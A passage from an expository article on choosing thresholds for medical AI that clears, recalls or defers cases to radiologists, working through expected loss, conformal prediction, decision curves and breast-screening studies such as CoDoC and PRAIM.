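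Consider two women who each have a 4% chance of cancer. The first estimate is firm, because it comes from a large group of very similar women. The second is vague, because the woman's earlier mammograms are at another hospital. If they show the same shadow as the new image, her risk is 0.2%. If the shadow is new, her risk is 38%. There are nine chances in ten that it is old, so her average risk is 4%. The expected losses are:

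| | Firm 4% | Vague 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear her | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall her | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Send her to the radiologist | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Settle her risk first, then choose | 0.18 | 0.10 |

If the system could only clear or recall, it should clear both women. If it can also defer, it should send both to the radiologist. The review is equally valuable for each woman, assuming the radiologist is equally accurate for both. Even with a firm estimate of 4%, a woman may have cancer, and the radiologist can help determine whether she does.

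The vagueness matters only if someone can get the old images. With them, the system could clear or recall the second woman without a review, saving 0.08 units, or about €100 if a needless recall counts as €1,200, as before. If her two possible risks had been 1% and 13%, the old images would have no value, because she would go to the radiologist either way. A rule that defers patients just because their estimates are vague would therefore defer the wrong patients.

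Ordinary confidence intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty about a patient's risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models at each of three sample sizes to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. When each model had 10,000 training patients and only the random sample differed, 95% of the estimates for a patient fell within a range that was 4 percentage points wide on average. With all the variations included, the range was 39 points. Confidence intervals reflect only the random sample, so an AI that abstains when its interval is wide would overlook most of this uncertainty.

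The models were still about equally accurate across all patients, and Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model only has to be useful at that level to justify its use. The ranges would probably be narrower in screening, where malignant tumours are less common than in their data (37%).

### What is a better estimate worth?

The same reasoning applies to whole groups of patients. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) defines the expected value of perfect information as the net benefit a hospital can expect to lose because it is unsure whether using a model is worthwhile.

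Suppose a hospital thinks that the true risk among women with a predicted risk of 0.4% is equally likely to be 0.4% or 0.8%. The average is 0.6%, so for now the hospital should send them all to the radiologist. If their true risk is 0.4%, it loses 103 units per 10,000 women on unnecessary reviews. Knowing the true risk would have a 50% chance of preventing this loss, so the information is worth about 51 units, or €62,000, per 10,000 women.

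A real study would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* gives methods for calculating the gain from a study of a given size. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) proposes another way to choose the size, based on the probability that the study will correctly identify the best strategy.

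### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even when the model's probabilities are wrong. It gives each patient a set of possible answers, which could be "cancer", "healthy", both or neither. Singh and colleagues use a version with four steps:

1. Choose an error level, such as 10%.
2. Take a calibration group of patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
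3. Sort the scores from low to high. With n patients, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate a score for each possible answer as if it were correct. Include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and defers if the set contains both or neither. On average, the sets will include the correct answer for at least 90% of new patients if those patients come from the same population as the calibration group.

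In screening, this guarantee can be useless. Among 999 women, about 10 have cancer, so the scores of the healthy women almost entirely determine the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.03, the set includes "healthy" when the predicted risk is 3% or less, and "cancer" only when it is 97% or more. The sets could leave out "cancer" for every woman who has it and still include the correct label more than 90% of the time.

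The class-conditional form, also called Mondrian, fixes this by calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome. Suppose 90% of women with cancer have a predicted risk of at least 0.5%, and 90% of healthy women have a predicted risk of at most 3%. The system then clears women below 0.5%, defers those between 0.5% and 3%, and recalls those above 3%. On average, it will clear no more than 10% of the women with cancer.

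Like Pauker and Kassirer's model, this method gives two thresholds, but it derives them from the chosen error level, not the harms. They would be the same whether a missed cancer were 5 or 500 times as bad as a needless recall. In this example, the system would immediately recall a woman with a 4% risk, at an expected loss of 0.96 units, compared with 0.18 if it sent her to the radiologist.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases that the AI decides alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) points out that a system could reach 90% by giving both answers for 90% of patients and one wrong answer for the other 10%. Every decision the AI made alone would then be wrong. The paper advises against using conformal prediction to choose which cases to automate.

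It also doesn't protect every group of patients. In another of their examples, sets that are right for 92% of white patients but only 62% of Black patients still meet a 90% target if 95% of patients are white. The class-conditional form wouldn't prevent this unless it also used separate cut-offs for each group.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration groups, but a hospital usually has only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. Their target coverage, the share of cases where the set includes the correct answer, was 90%. When they calibrated with 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, the problem disappeared. The class-conditional form needs enough cases of each outcome, so the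 rarer outcome determines how many patients are needed. At a prevalence of 1%, collecting 200 cancers takes about 20,000 women.

The coverage guarantee can fail when the patients or equipment change. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below the target on tissue images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Recalibrating with 1,000 of the new images restored coverage.

### The 2026 benchmark

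Singh and colleagues compared these methods on 15 datasets in which one outcome was less common than the other. Three were medical and covered hospital readmissions, thyroid disease, and breast lesions described by six measurements from mammograms. The others included credit card fraud and faults in trucks. They did 3,150 runs, using seven types of model, three calibration settings and ten random seeds.

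With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction included the rarer outcome in its prediction sets for only 30.5% of the cases that had it, while class-conditional conformal prediction included it for 92.2%.

It is less clear whether it saves money. With a false alarm costing 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.5, class-conditional prediction with deferral cost 0.313 per case. The paper's text gives 0.510 for a single cost-based threshold with no reviewer, but its main table gives 0.340. If these figures describe the same runs, the saving could be 39% or only 8%. Singh and colleagues also didn't test a pair of thresholds calculated from the harms and the review cost, so their benchmark doesn't show whether conformal prediction is better than the method described here.

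They also calculated a break-even review cost, the saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases deferred. For a perfect reviewer, it rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. The 4.35 is misleading because, as shown earlier, a review that costs more than one false alarm is never worthwhile. The single threshold probably did so badly because the probabilities were miscalibrated. If so, the hospital should fix them before paying for expensive reviews.

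### Cases unlike the training data

A model's calibration shows how reliable its predictions are for patients like those in the validation data, but not for cases unlike any of them. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up among retinal images. If a chest X-ray got into the mammogram queue and the model gave it a 0.1% risk of breast cancer, the system would clear the patient.

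Conformal prediction doesn't reliably catch this. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual case, but with two outcomes, whether the set is empty depends only on the predicted probability. In the screening example with a single cut-off, every woman with a predicted risk between 3% and 97% gets an empty set, however ordinary her image, while the chest X-ray gets the answer "healthy".

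A hospital therefore needs a separate rule that runs before the model and can send a case to a reviewer regardless of what probability the model would predict. Part of this rule can be a list of exclusions. The system that Kelly and colleagues tested did not accept images below a minimum size, examinations with missing or extra views, or women with breast implants. In their proposed workflow, two human readers would still read these cases.

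Valid mammograms that show a rare tumour or come from a new scanner are harder to recognise as unfamiliar. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveyed medical imaging models that classify an image by comparing it with stored examples. Such models could abstain when nothing matches, but only four of the survey's 101 core studies explicitly detected or rejected unfamiliar images.

Even an imperfect filter may be worth having. Suppose it wrongly sends 1% of ordinary mammograms to the radiologist, and the women affected have an average cancer risk of 0.1%. The unnecessary reviews lose about 6 units per 10,000 women screened. Finding a cancer that the system would have cleared gains about 17 units, so the gains offset the losses if the filter leads to one such discovery for every 28,000 women screened.

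Sometimes the best rule is to abstain on every mammogram from a particular machine. On one of the three machine types that Blum and colleagues studied, the AI flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, even with a cut-off chosen for that type. They suggest that programmes may need to stop using AI on some devices. They had already excluded 4,256 mammograms from a site whose machine was incompatible with the AI for much of the study, and another 485 that the AI couldn't process, together 17% of the original sample. Radiologists would have to read such cases as well as those in the abstention zone, so a hospital should include both when planning reviewer time.

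## Testing the thresholds with net benefit and decision curves

A well-calibrated model with carefully chosen thresholds can do less good than a simpler policy, such as having a radiologist read every image. A hospital can check for this by applying its thresholds to past patients with known outcomes and using a score that weighs cancers found against unneeded recalls.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Start from a policy of clearing everyone, and give it a score of zero. Compared with that policy, each true positive gains B and each false positive loses H. Divide the total by B, so that the unit becomes one true positive, and then by the number of patients, n:

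net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × H/B

The treatment threshold t is H/(B + H), so H/B equals t/(1 − t), the odds of disease at the threshold. In the mammogram example, t is 4.8% and H/B is 1/20, so the harm of 20 unneeded recalls equals the benefit of finding one cancer. The net benefit formula has no term for missed cancers, but each one lowers net benefit because it means one fewer true positive. Net benefit is highest when the system finds every cancer and recalls nobody else, and it then equals the prevalence.

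### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the treatment threshold. It is useful when people disagree about the harm ratio, because it shows whether the disagreement matters. The plot also includes lines for acting on everyone and acting on no one, since a hospital could do either without a model.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test. High-grade cancer is present in 10% of them, and a second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives these net benefits per 100 men:

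| Treatment threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the second test is positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

A doctor who would biopsy at a 5% risk should skip the second test and biopsy everyone. At a threshold of 10% or 20%, using the test is the best of the three options.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model beats treating no one when the disease rate among its positives is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone when the rate among its negatives is below the threshold. Here 31% of the men with a positive result and 6.9% of those with a negative one have high-grade cancer, so the test is worth using at thresholds between 6.9% and 31%.

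A model can rank patients well and still fail this comparison. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Vickers and his co-authors point out that dividing every prediction by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would then hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy. They cite a real prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and so did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

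### Adding the reviewer

Net benefit assumes that the model settles every case. For a system that defers, the natural change is to count the final decisions, whoever made them, and then subtract the cost of the reviews. With D deferred cases:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × H/B − (D/n) × c/B

This extension is not part of the published method, but it closely follows how the method handles tests that are themselves a burden. Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect version of the test to find one case. They then subtract the reciprocal of that number, the "test harm", from net benefit. In the mammogram example, 400 reviews are as bad as one missed cancer, so the test harm is 1/400, which is c/B. The only new step is to subtract it for deferred cases alone.

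Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them have cancer. As before, B = 20, H = 1 and c = 0.05. The counts below are invented. The last column gives net benefit in net true positives per 10,000 women.

| Policy | Cancers found | Unneeded recalls | Reviews | Net true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reviews everyone | 52 | 298 | 10,000 | 52 − 14.9 − 25 = 12.1 |
| AI decides alone | 52 | 900 | 0 | 52 − 45 = 7.0 |
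| AI clears 6,000 and defers 4,000 | 50 | 118 | 4,000 | 50 − 5.9 − 10 = 34.1 |

Deferral finds two fewer cancers than full review, but its net benefit is higher by the equivalent of 22 detected cancers. It avoids 180 unneeded recalls, which is equivalent to finding 9 cancers, and 6,000 reviews, which is equivalent to finding 15. Most of the advantage comes from saving the radiologist's time, so a hospital should check how much the result depends on c.

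| B | c | Review everyone | AI alone | AI with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 37.1 | 7.0 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 0.10 | −12.9 | 7.0 | 24.1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −62.9 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −27.8 | −38.0 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 46.8 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 48.9 |

At B = 20, deferral does best from c = 0, where reviews carry no weight, up to about c = 0.19, above which the AI alone does better. If c stays at 0.05, full review does better than deferral once B exceeds 240. At B = 240, the two extra cancers that deferral misses count as 480 units, the same as the 180 recalls and 6,000 reviews it avoids.

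The row for B = 300 slightly understates the benefit of deferral, because it assumes the system still clears the same 6,000 women. If a missed cancer were that bad, both thresholds would be lower and the system would clear fewer women. A proper decision curve recalculates the thresholds and the counts at every point.

### One curve for each deferral cost

The horizontal axis of a decision curve fixes H/B but not c, so a system that abstains needs a family of curves, perhaps for c = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. If deferral is best on all of them across the plausible thresholds, the hospital can choose it without measuring the cost of a radiologist's time more precisely. If the best choice differs between curves, the hospital has to measure that cost better.

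Anyone drawing the plot must also state whether c is a fixed fraction of H or of B. If c is always 0.05 of the harm of an unneeded recall, c/B shrinks towards the left of the plot, where B is large compared with H. If c is always 1/400 of the harm of a missed cancer, c/B stays the same across the plot. The two choices give the same c/B only at a threshold of 4.8%.

These curves require more data than an ordinary decision curve. The set of deferred cases changes with the thresholds, so the hospital needs a reviewer's decision on every case in the test set, including those the AI would clear.

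### A test on real mammograms

The nearest published work with such data is by Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran Mirai, an open-source model, on 114,229 screening mammograms that radiologists at one institution had already read. For each possible cut-off, they counted what would have happened if the AI had ruled out every woman at or below it and radiologists had decided the rest. They put no weights on the harms, but their counts fit the extended formula. With H = 1 and c = 0.05, it gives these totals for the whole group:

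| AI rules out | Reviews | Cancers found | Unneeded recalls | Net true positives, B = 20 | Net true positives, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 114,229 | 716 | 9,176 | −28 | 567 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 73,102 | 686 | 6,732 | 167 | 582 |
| Scores up to 0.20 | 29,009 | 575 | 3,373 | 334 | 527 |

At B = 20, ordinary screening at this institution is slightly worse than clearing every woman without review. Anyone who thinks the programme was worthwhile must believe B is higher or c is lower, which is another reason to doubt the harm ratio of 20.

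The best cut-off also changes a lot with B. Of the cut-offs that Bernstein and colleagues list, a score of 0.28 has the highest net benefit when B is 20, and a score of 0.04 does when B is 100. A hospital could not compare these scores directly with its thresholds as if they were probabilities, since only 2.2% of the women who scored above 0.20 had cancer.

Bernstein and colleagues describe the 0.20 cut-off as "mathematically optimal" because it maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. At this prevalence, maximising the index implicitly treats one cancer ruled out as being as bad as 131 needless reviews. If each needless review carries a harm of 0.05 plus an 8% chance of an unneeded recall, the right number is about 126 when B = 20, so the cut-off happens to do well. When B = 100, the right number is about 630, and the cut-off is worse than having no AI.

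Radiologists might do better with fewer images to read. Bernstein and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that radiologists would then find 30% of the cancers they had missed among the women the AI kept. At the 0.20 cut-off, they would find about 20 more cancers, which brings the total for B = 100 to 547, still below the 567 for full review.

The paper also discusses a 2025 proposal by Fan and colleagues to judge rule-out systems by expected utility, and argues that the relative utilities are hard to define and justify. That is true, but the Youden index also implicitly assumes relative utilities.

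### Misreading the curve

The most common mistake is to adopt the threshold where the decision curve is highest. Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, for a model that detects bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. They report that net benefit was best at a threshold of about 0.5 and conclude that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there.

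Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding. The threshold expresses how bad a missed metastasis is relative to a false alarm, and a plot can't change that. A threshold of 0.5 means that the two errors are equally bad, which few oncologists would accept. Below 0.3, the model's curve overlapped with the line for treating everyone. So if a missed metastasis is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, using the model had no advantage over treating every patient.

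For a calibrated model, the gain over the better of the two default policies is always largest where the threshold equals the prevalence, so the position of the peak depends on who is in the test set. Metastases were present in 44% of this test set, partly because it included an outside collection of 197 patients who all had them. Without that collection, the prevalence would be 29%, and a calibrated model's peak would move to a threshold of 29% even though the harms were the same.

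*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) makes a related mistake. Its model's net benefit was highest at low thresholds, and the paper suggests that the model may be especially valuable for spotting depression early. But net benefit is nearly always highest at low thresholds, because false positives carry little weight there. The line for treating everyone is also highest there, so only the gap between the two lines measures what the model adds.

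Changing the net benefit formula can do more damage than misreading a decision curve. In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) used mammograms from 663,606 women and defined two new versions of net benefit. One version goes down each time the AI correctly clears a healthy woman, and the other goes up with each false alarm. The researchers set the AI's cut-off where the two curves cross, but the crossing point of such curves has no meaning in decision theory.

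A hospital can legitimately search for the best cut-off on a model's score while holding the harms fixed, as in the Mirai example, but it is a mistake to use the search to set the harms. Searching overstates the benefit when the hospital picks the cut-off and measures its benefit on the same patients. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) recommends cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients whose data were not used to make it.

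Decision curves often cover thresholds that nobody would use. Mali and colleagues plotted theirs across the full range, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, first asked clinicians in several countries what range was reasonable for ADNEX. This model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. The clinicians' answers ranged from 5% to 40%. For the mammogram, harm ratios from 10 to 100 correspond to thresholds from 9.1% down to 1%, which would take up about a twelfth of an axis running from 0 to 100%.

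Another mistake is to report an abstaining system's accuracy only on the cases it kept. When Mali and colleagues set aside the 20% of patients about whom their model was least certain, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.86 on the rest, up from 0.83 overall. On the patients set aside, it was 0.51, about chance level. Someone still has to diagnose those patients, and the 0.86 does not reflect how accurate those diagnoses are.

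In the invented screening example, the AI is right about 99.97% of the 6,000 women it clears. If the radiologist found only 30 instead of 50 of the 58 cancers among the deferred women, that percentage would stay the same, but the net benefit would fall from 34.1 to 14.1.

### Expected cost and cost curves

A hospital can also add up each policy's expected loss, measured as before in units of one unneeded recall. In the screening example, the total is 958 units for full review, 1,060 for the AI alone and 518 for deferral, compared with 1,200 for clearing everyone. Subtracting each policy's total from 1,200 and dividing by 20 gives 12.1, 7.0 and 34.1 again.

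Analysts who use net benefit apply the treatment threshold to the model's predictions as they stand, while those who use expected cost often search for the cut-off that minimises it. Van Calster and colleagues show the difference using data from 894 women with ovarian tumours. With a harm ratio of 9, the treatment threshold is 10%, where the ADNEX model had a net benefit of 0.44, against 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost was 6%. ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, and the lower cut-off partly compensated for that.

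Net benefit measures what the hospital would gain by using the model as it is, and the minimised cost measures what it could gain after correcting the cut-off. I would want both before buying a system, since a large gap between them means recalibration is worthwhile.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to plot that gap on a decision curve. At each threshold, the paper plots the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the model's score could give. The distance between this "upper envelope" and the model's own curve is the most net benefit that recalibration could add.

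They also compare decision curves with cost curves, which plot expected cost against the relative harm of the two errors. One kind, the Brier curve, makes B and H add up to 2 at every threshold, so that B = 2(1 − t) and H = 2t. Its height converts directly into net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence − cost/(2(1 − t))

At any single threshold, the two curves therefore always favour the same model. They can disagree when averaged over several thresholds, because a decision curve gives a true positive the same value at every threshold and a Brier curve does not. Neither assumption always holds. For example, doctors may use a lower threshold for younger men with suspected prostate cancer because finding it early gains them more years of life, and a true positive at that lower threshold is then worth more.

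Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 100% gives the Brier score, a common measure of a model's overall accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging only over the thresholds that matter, such as 5% to 20%. For a system that defers, comparing policies at a few agreed values of B and c is simpler than averaging and hides less detail.

### How much of the difference is chance?

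A test set of another 10,000 women would give different counts. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, quantify this uncertainty. They start by treating every possible value of the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as equally likely, then update those probabilities with the data. If a radiologist found 52 cancers and missed 8, for example, the sensitivity follows a beta distribution with parameters 53 and 9. Software draws thousands of combinations from these distributions and calculates the net benefit of every policy for each draw. The share of draws in which a policy has the highest net benefit estimates the probability that it is the best.

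They applied this to ADNEX with data from 2,403 patients. At a threshold of 6%, its net benefit exceeded that of treating everyone by 0.014 (95% credible interval 0.009 to 0.018), and the probability that it was useful was over 99.9%. The separate intervals for the two policies overlapped, which could easily mislead a reader. The difference between the two net benefits is much more certain than either one because both depend on the same uncertain prevalence and so rise and fall together.

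At a threshold of 41%, ADNEX's net benefit was only 0.003 higher than that of a hypothetical existing test, with a 74% probability of being better. Researchers disagree about whether to switch on such evidence. Vickers and colleagues would still choose the option with the higher expected utility, just as a person hurrying home should take the bus that has been quicker on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Cruz and Korthauer leave the question open, but note that replacing an established practice too early can have costs that a hospital can't recover. That seems a better reason to add the cost of switching to the calculation than to demand a fixed level of certainty.

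The usual alternative, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and works poorly when prevalence is low. In simulations with a prevalence of 1% and a weak model, the samples often contained no one with a predicted risk above a high threshold. The bootstrap intervals then shrank to zero width, and at a threshold of 75% the 95% intervals almost never contained the true net benefit. The Bayesian intervals remained reliable, though they depended more on the starting assumptions.

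In the screening example, full review and deferral treat 4,000 of the women identically, so the comparison depends on the other 6,000. The recalls and radiologist time from reviewing them total 480 units, and the review found two cancers. If we use the same starting assumption as Cruz and Korthauer and treat the other counts as exact, the 95% interval for the average number of cancers review would find per 6,000 such women is 0.6 to 7.2.

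At B = 20, review would have to find 24 cancers to be worthwhile, so deferral is almost certainly better. At B = 100, it would have to find 4.8, and the probability that deferral is better drops to 86%. At B = 240, the two options tie exactly on the observed counts, but the probability is only 32% because treating all rates as equally likely is equivalent to adding one cancer to the data. With so few cancers, a hospital should use earlier screening results to choose a more realistic starting assumption, or collect more data. If 60,000 cleared women had 20 cancers that review would find, the probability at B = 100 would rise above 99.9%.

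## Breast screening as a worked case

Mammography has the best evidence on AI that decides some cases and defers others. None of the main studies reports choosing its thresholds by weighing a missed cancer against an unneeded recall. *Triage with AI*, an early version of the Mirai analysis described above, calls it "presently unclear" how to set such a threshold. But the results show how much each system changes false recalls and radiologists' time for each additional cancer found or missed. A screening programme can compare the figures for recalls and time with its own harm ratio.

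Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third reader or a meeting settles doubtful cases. Leaving one exam to the AI therefore saves at least two readings.

### Decision referral and CoDoC

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed "decision referral", in which the AI clears exams it confidently classifies as normal, flags those it classifies as highly suspicious and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In a simulation on past German exams, this approach correctly cleared 63% of them and raised radiologists' sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and their specificity by 1.0.

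*Decision Referral*, from Vara, the company behind the software, describes how the company looked for thresholds. Clearing exams automatically avoids false alarms but can miss cancers, while flagging suspicious exams finds cancers but adds false alarms. Vara looked for a pair of thresholds that would improve on both the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity. Such a pair does better than the radiologist at every harm ratio, so there is no need to specify one. If several pairs qualify, choosing between them requires a harm ratio.

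CoDoC, a system from Google, learns from past cases when to trust an existing AI. For each case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease, but not the images (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

Suppose the AI would clear women with a certain score. Deferring them helps those who have cancer and whom the radiologist would recall, and harms those who are healthy and whom the radiologist would also recall. CoDoC estimates how common each group is at that score. Its comparison amounts to:

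advantage of deferring = λ × (share of all women with cancer who have this score and whom the radiologist recalls) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the radiologist recalls)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. When the AI would recall a woman, deferring to the radiologist changes the outcome only if the radiologist clears her, which helps her if she is healthy and harms her if she has cancer. CoDoC defers at scores where the advantage of deferring is positive, so it doesn't need the doubtful assumption that a radiologist is equally accurate at every score.

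When past cases include few cancers, many cut-offs look equally good on them. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) smooth the estimates so that the advantage changes sign at definite scores. On a small American dataset, this worked better than searching directly for cut-offs, and on large datasets it worked about equally well.

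The choice of λ could account for the harms. Expected harm is lowest when λ/(1 − λ) equals the odds of disease among the women screened multiplied by the harm ratio. At a prevalence of 1%, a harm ratio of 20 gives a λ of 0.17, and a λ of 0.5 implies a harm ratio of 99. The researchers instead looked for settings that kept the clinicians' sensitivity and improved their specificity, or the reverse. CoDoC can also include a penalty for each deferral, but the researchers left the size of that penalty to later research.

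In a test on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. However, the preprint reports specificities of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, which imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%.

Another setting raised CoDoC's sensitivity from 68.3% to 71.0% but lowered its specificity from 96.9% to 95.1%. Since 414 of the women had cancer, this change would add about 41 false recalls for each extra cancer found. If the two settings need similar amounts of reading, a programme with a harm ratio of 20 should prefer the more specific one.

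Deferral doesn't always help. The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the two best systems, no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have improved results much, even one fitted to the test data.

### PRAIM: radiologists still read every exam

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, reports a study of decision referral in ordinary practice rather than in a simulation on past cases. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged exams it classified as normal with high confidence, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist marked an exam as normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" prompted a second look.

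The thresholds were chosen so that, on average, 60% of exams would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. These were workload targets and did not account for the harms of errors.

In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised. Several of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

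In the control group, the AI rated 107,164 exams normal, and both radiologists read them without its help. They recalled 1,162 of these women and found 25 cancers, which left 1,137 false recalls, or 45 per cancer found. Leaving such exams unread would therefore be right at any harm ratio below 45, even if radiologists' time cost nothing. Given sampling error alone, the true number of false recalls per cancer could be anywhere from about 31 to 70.

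PRAIM also measured reading times, for which the running example used an invented figure. Radiologists took 39 seconds on average to read an exam with the normal tag. At €120 an hour, two readings cost €2.60, or about 0.002 units if an unneeded recall counts as €1,200, as before. The radiologists falsely recalled 1.1% of the women in this group, compared with the 3% assumed in the example. With these two figures, the lower threshold drops from 0.46% to about 0.07%.

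That is still above the average risk in the group, which is about 0.03% if radiologists found 87% of the cancers. But some of the tagged women may be above 0.07%, and an average can't show how many. The calculation also leaves out the meetings where three or more radiologists discussed about 5% of these exams.

The safety net caused far fewer false recalls per cancer found than reading the normal exams did. It led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 1.7 false recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second reader might have caught some of them.

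### Letting the AI clear and recall

In a simulation on 41,469 Dutch exams, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues let the AI decide both to recall and not to recall. Their AI gives each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. Exams on which the AI is uncertain go to double reading. It decides the others alone by comparing the probability with a recall threshold.

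The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. They judged the result by whether it matched double reading and did not weight either type of error. Entropy, the uncertainty measure they chose, is the same for a probability of 5% as for one of 95%. A threshold on entropy is therefore a single confidence cut-off, which is suitable only if the two types of error are equally bad.

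The AI decided 38% of exams. The combined system found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. It therefore found 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 exams while leaving 380 unread, or one additional missed cancer per 3,800 unread exams.

The rate of missed cancers per unread exam is very uncertain. The test half had about 20,700 exams, so the difference in detection amounts to about two cancers, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from zero to four. RSNA's other figures are also inconsistent with each other. A picture caption describes the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed, while the sensitivities for the exams it decided, 85.4% against 88.9%, suggest a difference of nearly three. If the count is two, the usual 95% interval runs from one missed cancer per 1,100 unread exams to one per 33,000.

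The trade-off is similar in other programmes. The German figure is one cancer per 4,300 exams. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which AI triage reduced reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If we assume that screening there finds 6.5 cancers per 1,000 exams, that is one missed cancer per 4,000 exams removed from reading.

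The Dutch and German systems differ greatly in what they save in return. The Dutch system avoids only about one false recall for each cancer it misses, partly because the AI also recalls women itself, and about 19% of the recalls would happen without a radiologist. Nearly all of its benefit is therefore saved reading time, and at 39 seconds a reading, 3,800 double readings are worth only about 8 units, compared with 20 for a missed cancer.

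Verboom suggests that women might find the system more acceptable if radiologists checked the AI's recalls. This would add back only about 5 of the 380 exams saved per 1,000. But as with the upper threshold, radiologists who wrongly overruled the AI could still do more harm than the check prevents.

### The Spanish trial

In 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published a prospective trial in which AI replaced radiologists on low-risk exams. The trial compared two reading strategies for 31,301 women in Córdoba, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, exams that the software classed as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial relied on the software's risk category, and the published accounts give no harm ratio as the basis for it.

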